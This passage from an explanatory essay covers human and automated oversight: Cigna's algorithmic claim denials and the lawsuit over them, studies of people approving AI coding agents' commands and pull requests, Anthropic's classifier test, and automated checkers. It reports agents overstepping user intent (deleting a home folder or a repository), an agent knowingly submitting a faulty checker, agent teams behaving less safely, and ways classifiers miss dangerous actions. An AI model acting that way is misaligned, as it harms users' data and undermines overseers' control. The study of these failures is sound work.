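This argument has some merit. A doctor might spend an hour confirming a rule that a certain test is useless for a certain condition, then approve 3,000 denials that follow from it. The average would be 1.2 seconds per claim, even though the doctor had checked the rule thoroughly.

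But checking the rule would not reveal a mistake in an individual claim. If a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, or a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, the claim would look the same as an unjustified one. The doctor could only tell the difference from the patient's records, and Cigna does not list those records among the things its doctors reviewed. An appeal might correct the error later, but only if the patient or clinic files one. So on Cigna's own account, its doctors probably did check the rule for faults, but their approval was nominal for any error that only the patient's records could reveal.

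Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, described catching such an error in a different process, in which doctors decide whether to approve treatment in advance. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her managers told her to work faster and warned that she might lose her job. Her account illustrates how time pressure can weaken a reviewer's authority, though it doesn't show how PxDx worked.

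### What the court has decided so far

Under the patients' health plans, a medical director had to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because, even by the plaintiffs' account, doctors were using the software.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plans. He wrote that under this reading an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and held that this conflicted with the plans' plain language.

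The ruling resembles the Uber judgment but has a narrower basis, because the judge was interpreting a promise in particular insurance plans and did not set a general standard for human involvement. At this stage he also had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he made no finding about how long the doctors spent or what they read.

Cigna won other parts of the motion. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim reviewed through PxDx. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

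One of the other three withdrew in August 2026 under a *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs, who want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its employees under oath. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed later that month, the two sides proposed March 2027 as the date for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

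## People approving the work of AI coding agents

The filings in the Cigna case can't show how many wrong denials the company's doctors would have caught. Measuring that would require adding known errors to the doctors' queue and counting how many they caught. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, arranged a test of this kind for people who supervise AI coding agents and published the results in August 2026.

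When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login page, the agent reads the project's files, edits the code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

### Permission for a command and review of a change

While an agent works, it may ask permission to run a *command*, a short text instruction that can list files, install software or erase a folder. The developer sees the command and allows or refuses it.

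When the work is finished, the agent or developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the project's code. A reviewer compares the old and new versions and can approve the changes, ask for corrections or just comment. If the changes are accepted, someone *merges* them, making them part of the project.

These approvals guard against different faults. A command takes effect immediately, may be impossible to undo, and may leave no trace in the code. If the agent deletes a database or reads a file of passwords while repairing the login page, the pull request can still contain a perfect repair, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect anything. A developer could also judge every command correctly and still end up with code that doesn't work.

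### How users answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But when Claude asks users to approve a plan for the work, they reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they want, whereas most commands are routine steps, such as running a test. If only 3% of commands deserved a refusal, an ideal reviewer would also approve 97%.

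Users' settings are stronger evidence because they show people giving up the check altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Almost half of users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run also allows one that deletes files.

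Commands that run under such rules produce no prompts, so they don't count towards the 97%. A narrow rule can sensibly save attention for riskier commands, but a rule for all of Python approves commands that nobody has seen or could have predicted.

In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

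### The planted command

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

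The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations first, so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage examines what was flagged. Reading files and editing code inside the project don't go through the classifier.

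Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, which experiments in a later section test more directly.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, however, so the two rates come from different people. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts than people who stop to read, so they may be more common among the testers who had already handled 50 prompts. Choosing at random when to show the command would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

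Loss of attention during the session also explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. Most of the failure was there from the start, perhaps because testers had learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, didn't understand the commands or saw no reason to worry about a test environment.

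### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported how far the two sets of decisions overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
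| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either refusal is enough to stop a command, the person and the classifier together stop 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Also asking a person about every command would therefore have raised the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers stopped six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If the two checks had been independent, the testers' 13.6% detection rate would have stopped about 16 of the missed commands, so the checks together would have caught slightly more. The most likely reason for the difference is that the less obvious commands were hard for both to detect.

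The testers saw the dangerous command among a stream of ordinary ones. People might read commands more carefully, and so add more to a classifier's checks, if they saw only the few it flagged as doubtful, but the experiment did not test this.

### Reasons to be cautious about the result

Anthropic had an interest in a large gap, because it sells the product that did better and published the result while announcing that it would make auto mode the default. The gap is large enough that small errors in the study are unlikely to reverse the result, but the exact percentages are less certain.

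The artificial environment is a more serious problem. A paid tester has little to lose if a command would erase customer records in a practice project, and may assume that the organisers have made everything safe, whereas a developer has a strong reason to protect her own company's records. Real users could therefore do better than 13.6%. They could also do worse, since the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

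The article also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught the same share of dangerous commands as the group did, just as Paul caught a few faulty payment requests by chance. Claude Code's real users refuse only 3% of prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, they were at least more suspicious of dangerous commands than of safe ones.

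Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone is careless most of the time or a few people are always careful. The difference matters to a company deciding whom to put in charge of an agent. Anthropic made its comparison with a typical user, and a developer who reads every command could do far better.

The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the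 project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some of the agents' oversteps when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

An attentive user has an advantage over an automated reviewer when approval depends on what a request meant, because the person who wrote "clean up the PR" knows what they meant by it. That knowledge matters little when a command is obviously dangerous whatever the user wanted.

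Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if serious harm was equally common in both modes.

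### What a prompt leaves out

Reading a command closely may not be enough to judge it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home folder. The agent left out the punctuation mark that would have made "~" an ordinary character, so the command deleted the home folder instead. A user would have had to notice the missing mark to prevent this.

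Some effects of a command don't appear in its text. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary-looking instruction to build a program. If one of the program's downloaded components is malicious, the build can run a hidden script that reads the user's private security keys. The approval prompt shows only the build instruction, much as Citibank's warning about the Revlon payment left out the amount.

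### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or administrator had already chosen another setting. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. In its earlier post, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully.

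In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from a bad approval by either a person or an automated system.

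The advice about high-stakes changes makes sense only if the person reviewing them does better than the testers did. A user who has approved routine commands all afternoon may check a change to a live database no more carefully than those commands. Requiring human approval only for a few important actions would at least remove most of the repetition.

### Developers who check code but not commands

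Many developers who say they carefully review their agents' code also say they often approve some types of action without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

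Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that hearing about such problems makes developers less careful.

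Developers who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action with little or no checking, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The findings rely on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

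### Rising approval of agents' code

A diff shows reviewers exactly what will change, which is more than a permission prompt offers, so they might keep checking pull requests properly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using records from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

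They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles, from the earliest to the latest:

| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates are low because many reviews contain only comments, and a reviewer may comment several times before approving a change. These rates aren't comparable with the 97% for permission prompts.

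The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two ends of the scale, and people with many reviews influence it more. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose modestly, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

The median time from a pull request's submission to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This can't show whether reviewers read more slowly or more quickly, because it includes the time before they opened the pull request, unlike the Utah warrant study, which timed readers from when they opened the document. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers probably had longer queues.

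To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time for agents and 37.8% for humans. By June, they were about ten percentage points more likely to approve agents' work. General leniency would have raised both rates, so the agents, or how people saw them, must have changed.

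### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. The main alternative is that reviewers' trust was justified. Agents may have produced better code over those months, or reviewers may have learned that it was more reliable than they had feared. In either case, more approvals would be the right response.

An invented example shows why approval rates can't settle this. Suppose that a reviewer receives 100 changes from an agent, that 40 of them are faulty, and that she catches 75% of the faulty ones and never rejects a sound one. She rejects 30 changes. A year later, she rejects only 15 out of 100. The agent may have improved, or she may have stopped checking so closely:

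| | At first | Later, if the code is better | Later, if the checks are weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes submitted | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Changes rejected | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Changes approved | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Faulty changes approved | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The approval rate rises from 70% to 85% in both cases, but the number of faulty changes that get through falls by half in one and more than doubles in the other. Only information about code quality can distinguish them.

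Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments suggests habituation, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. They also found that the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. But comments mainly record the problems a reviewer raises. If the reviewer in the example writes one comment for each fault she finds, her comments fall from 30 to 15 in both cases. Fewer comments are therefore weak evidence about how closely anyone read the code.

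In a statistical model, approval was more closely linked to the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed than to the date. If better agents explained the rise in approval, the date ought to matter more. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so there was little data to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Many developers also review the work of agents they have instructed themselves. As they learn to give better instructions, they may receive better code, so justified trust would also grow with experience.

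The comparison with human-written code also does not settle whether habituation explains the rising approval. Better AI models would improve agents' pull requests but not those written by people, which fits the diverging approval rates as well as habituation does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if that quality improved.

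Some of the same researchers returned to the data three months later. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) expected reviewers' comments to have become vaguer and more repetitive, but found no decline in vocabulary, technical detail or requests for specific action. This is slight evidence against habituation, although it covers only the reviews in which people still wrote something. The second study also describes no clear trend in approval of human-written code, whereas the first described a decline. Like the first, it lacked data on defects after merging.

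### What happened to the code afterwards

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, partly fills this gap with pull requests from the same collection and roughly the same months. He looked for signs that projects had undone, or *reverted*, merged changes within 90 days. His figures can be set beside the approval rates for each agent in *Habituation at the Gate*:

| Agent | Approval, earlier half | Approval, later half | Reverted within 90 days |
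|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 35.5% | 37.3% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 39.8% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Copilot | 28.1% | 37.2% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 33.0% | 36.8% | 14.5% |

The revert rate for human-written changes was 11.5%. People approved all four agents' work at nearly the same rate in the later half of their reviews, although Devin's revert rate was more than twice Codex's. If reviewers' trust had closely followed quality, they should have favoured Codex.

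The comparison is only suggestive. The approval figures for Codex and Cursor come from 51 and 18 reviewers, and the agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later edits of a change's main file, so he may have counted some that undid other work. He also gives one rate for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether any agent improved while its approval rate rose.

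Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later edits replaced lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but corrections replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Automated scans also found more security weaknesses in the agents' code.

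Agents' code tended to need more later maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without any review. The increase was about 6% for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not be the cause. Still, the results make it harder to argue that agents' code had become so reliable that review no longer mattered.

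### More code than people can review

The most detailed picture of reviewers under pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

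The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers (discussed in a later section) took over much of the reviewing.

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and dealt with the rest quickly, which would explain the increase without habituation. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have reviewed them less carefully because AI wrote them.

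Lighter human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. Reverts didn't become more common as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This gives some support to the view that the trust was justified, or at least that the company could manage with fewer human reviews. But someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues had no data on customer-facing failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

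Human review of agents' pull requests may have become more common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 over 50% of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. The researchers present this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported.

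The two findings are compatible, though, because one is about coverage and the other tries to measure depth. A project could start reviewing every change while its reviewers read less of each one. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on definitions. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer's review counts as independent, and less if it doesn't.

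### What reviewers say and what they accept

Reviewers mostly say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would withhold approval from an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

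Some behaviour is consistent with this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But the extra rounds may mean that the code needed more correction. And in Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers had come to approve agents' work more readily than other people's by June 2025.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. In it, 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed changes, some of them wrong, that were labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers were more likely to accept wrong changes when the code was more complex. If that holds in ordinary work, reviewers who intend to be stricter with AI may still approve its mistakes when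 the code is hard to follow.

The experiment did not follow the developers over months, so it can't show whether their checks became weaker with experience. Researchers could test for habituation directly by planting known, equally difficult faults in pull requests that the same people review early and late. If the reviewers caught a smaller share of the later faults, that would be evidence of weaker checking, even if the agents' code had improved in the meantime.

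## Automated checkers that pass work without testing it

When people can't review AI-written code fast enough, software often takes over the checking, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. A program checks the 400th item the same way as the first, but it can approve work without testing the part that is broken.

### Three kinds of automated check

Suppose a dentist asks a coding agent for a web page where patients can book appointments. The finished page looks good but has a serious fault: two patients can book the same slot. Three kinds of automated checker could all pass it:

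- A *fixed program* runs the same tests every time. It might book one appointment and confirm that the page displays "Booked". It never tries to book that slot again.
- A *model judge* is a language model that reaches a verdict from a description, a screenshot or a transcript of the agent's work. It might read the agent's statement that double bookings are impossible, see a tidy calendar in the screenshot, and approve without using the page.
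- A *testing agent* uses the page and chooses its own tests. It might book slots on several days, cancel one and enter an invalid phone number. All of this works, so it approves the page without trying the same slot twice.

Each of them could also have caught the fault. A programmer could add a second booking to the fixed program, the judge might detect the mistake if it read the code, and the agent might choose the right test on another run. Two approvals from a testing agent can therefore be based on quite different tests. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code is a model judge, because it decides from text without running the command.

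Automated checkers with fixed rules have passed real web pages that had serious faults. Lighthouse, a Google tool, scores a page from 0 to 100 for accessibility, including how well disabled people can use it. Web Directions' *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* describes an experiment in which the developer Manuel Matuzović tried to make a site as inaccessible as possible while still scoring 100.

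### How often coding agents check their own work

Coding agents can test their work after each edit, but they seldom do. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven coding models on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents solve problems by typing commands. An agent works in turns, and in each turn it can edit files or run commands. After a turn with an edit, agents ran a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run only 6.2–13.6% of the time, depending on the model. Counting checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%.

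The figures show that agents usually build further changes on top of ones they haven't tested yet. The share of work that was never checked could be well below 90%, because an agent that makes ten edits in a row and then runs every test would score 10%, although the final tests covered all ten edits. The researchers could also count only the checks they recognised.

Zhang and colleagues then compared 17 ways of making agents check more, which fall into four groups:

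- *Instructions* at the start tell the agent to run its work, inspect the output and fix any faults.
- *Reminders* arrive while the agent is working, for example after each edit.
- *Completion gates* stop the agent when it tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect its changes or run checks, while others reject the work and tell it to continue.
- A *critic* is a separate model that examines the work and sends its findings back to the agent for repair.

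The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. SWE-bench Verified is a second benchmark, where agents fix faults in real software. Without added checking, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, as a multiple of the usual cost |
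|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject the work |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The critic gave the most consistent gains for the money. On SWE-bench Verified, the best gate and the best critic had nearly equal results, but the gate cost about 50% more. Each model attempted only about 30 tasks per benchmark, three times each, so differences of a point or two between designs may be chance.

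A task counts as solved only if the agent repairs the fault in time, so these gains don't measure how often the critic finds faults. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't finish cleaning up after the user cancelled a job, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing it.

### Checks that ran but missed the fault

After reminders phrased as messages from the user, the agents ran some command within two turns at least 90% of the time, and a recognised check 58% to 72% of the time. But the checks were sometimes too shallow. One agent had to fix a document's layout by swapping certain words. It confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked that some of its swaps were invalid. Another had to speed up a database query. It confirmed that the new query returned the same results as the old one but missed the speed requirement. Logs of both runs would accurately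 show that the agents had checked their work.

Checking can also do damage. One agent that had received checking instructions deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed the mechanism that published the website, and the agent failed a task that the same model had passed without the instructions.

The critic did better partly because it ran tests that the agent had not. One agent wrote a search pattern to find dates in log lines that also contained a network address, tested it, and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern failed to find the date. The agent had assumed that the address always came first, so its own tests were unlikely to reveal the mistake.

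The agent was Qwen3.7-Plus, and in every run the critic was a different model that came to the work fresh, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a fresh start. Some critics also received the agent's full working history, which might have primed them to accept its assumptions, like the second nurse who hears the dose before calculating it. The history helped on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified and made the critic less useful on a third set of tasks, which consisted of 18 visual tasks such as building a game.

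On those visual tasks, human raters compared each result with one made without added checking, and didn't know which was which. They preferred the work that had passed through a critic more often than they preferred the other version, by 13 to 24 percentage points depending on the design. The instructions and reminders tested on the same tasks made the results slightly worse, if anything.

In a test on Terminal-Bench, the first critic raised the share of solved tasks from 56.8% to 62.7%, but adding three more raised it only to 65.8%. This fits the Revlon payment calculation, in which extra checkers add little if they miss the same faults. Some faults may also have been too hard for the agent to repair.

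### Reading the data or looking at the screen

A critic that can run tests has an advantage over a model judge that only sees what happened on screen. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a judge misses. They built tasks in 33 desktop applications and, with the help of AI, wrote fixed programs that checked the results by reading the exact contents of files and settings. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps that seemed most relevant, and looked at screenshots of those steps. It could ask for more screenshots if needed.

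People judged the results of 120 tasks. The fixed programs' verdicts matched the human ones on 113 tasks (94%), and the model judge's matched on 95 (79%).

Wei and colleagues explain that important mistakes are often tiny on screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells finds one of them empty. In tasks with many typed commands, the evidence may also have scrolled out of view.

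Much of the fixed programs' lead came from debugging, in which a language model helped to find the errors. The researchers ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and had a language model judge the results separately. Where its verdicts differed from the programs', they looked for the cause. The fixed program was wrong in 76 cases, and an automated process repaired 68 of these. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on only 85.2% of the 120 tasks with human verdicts, or about 102 tasks. The repairs therefore account for about 11 of the 18 tasks that separated the two methods.

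The comparison also favours fixed programs because the benchmark left out 17 tasks that such programs could not fully check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to verify that it connects the right two boxes. A model judge is more useful for such questions. The agreement figures also combine two kinds of mistake, passing faulty work and failing sound work, so they don't measure how often a checker catches faulty work.

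### Checkers that reject correct work

A checker that fails all work is useless, but it would seem perfect to someone who tested it only on faulty work, because its detection rate would be 100%. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents often write checkers like this.

Agents using 19 models were given the instructions for 222 tasks and asked to write a program that would accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one. Each program was then tested on hidden solutions, 1,566 correct and 3,427 incorrect. The incorrect ones included ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the program.

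Every model's checkers were better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. GPT-6-astra's checkers had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of the incorrect solutions and accepting 67.4% of the correct ones.

Checkers that failed every solution to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the records of nine models. Testing one of these checkers on a single correct solution would make the problem obvious.

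In one task, a bank's customer service agent was asked to close a credit card. The rules allowed it to look up the customer's past disputes, but the checker's list of permitted actions left this out. The checker rejected all nine correct solutions for containing an unsupported action. The agent that wrote the checker had used all its allowed test runs without seeing the checker accept a correct solution. It acknowledged this and submitted the checker anyway.

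Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty checkers. In eight cases, including the bank task, the agent never saw its checker pass a complete correct solution. In the other eight, the agent did test correct solutions, but only ones that fitted its mistaken rule. For example, one checker wrongly prohibited changes to certain files, and the agent tried only solutions that left those files alone, so more tests of that kind wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The researchers recommend also testing correct solutions that differ in ways the task allows, though they didn't measure how well this works. They chose the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

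If a tool often rejects sound work, its users have a reason to override it, which can weaken the check over time. Citigroup's traders similarly clicked through pop-ups that usually had harmless causes.

### Skipped tests that count as passed

Checkers in professionally built benchmarks have passed work without testing it. Before using existing tasks, Yin and colleagues audited the checkers that came with them and excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another, the checker opened a web page in a browser to test whether a hidden script would trigger an alert. If the browser failed to start, no alert appeared, so the page passed.

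These 36 tasks all came from Terminal-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues also used. If their version had the same faults, they counted some unsolved tasks as solved. That alone would not explain the critic's advantage, because the same graders scored every design.

Some widely used software treats skipped checks this way on purpose. On GitHub, a project can require certain automated checks to pass before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job still reports its status as "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if the check is required. This lets a project skip its slow tests when a change only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. But if a badly written rule skips the tests for a change to the payment code, the skipped job also reports "Success".

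CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software projects, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes. *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* announced that the company would instead not report them at all, so that required checks must run and pass before a merge. However, a legitimate skip can then hold up a harmless change.

### How a record can overstate a check

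Detail can be lost each time one system passes a result to another. Suppose a shop has 50 tests for its website. One night, 38 pass and the system skips the 12 payment tests because a server is down. The testing service reports "Success", the release system records this as "Tested", and a manager's monthly report lists the new version as "fully verified". The report is wrong about payments, which were not tested, even though nobody lied.

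A digital signature would not solve this, because it only confirms who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. If the testing service signs the word "Success", the release system can be sure where the message came from, but the 12 payment tests are still missing. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital certificates from the body that sets web standards, warns that verifying a certificate does not establish that its claims are true.

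AI agents can lose uncertainty in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers a question by comparing dates. Its final answer sounds confident, but may hide doubts about whether it picked the right founder and compared the exact dates. A checker that receives only the answer has no indication that it needs a closer look. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, found that summaries can also drop the note that a claim was unverified. Some record formats, covered in a later section, keep "not verified" visible.

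### Agents that check less in a team

When several agents share a job, each may test only its own part, leaving the whole untested. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that teams of AI agents could behave less safely than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

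In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

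The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with two other Claude models, and five points or less with the remaining two.

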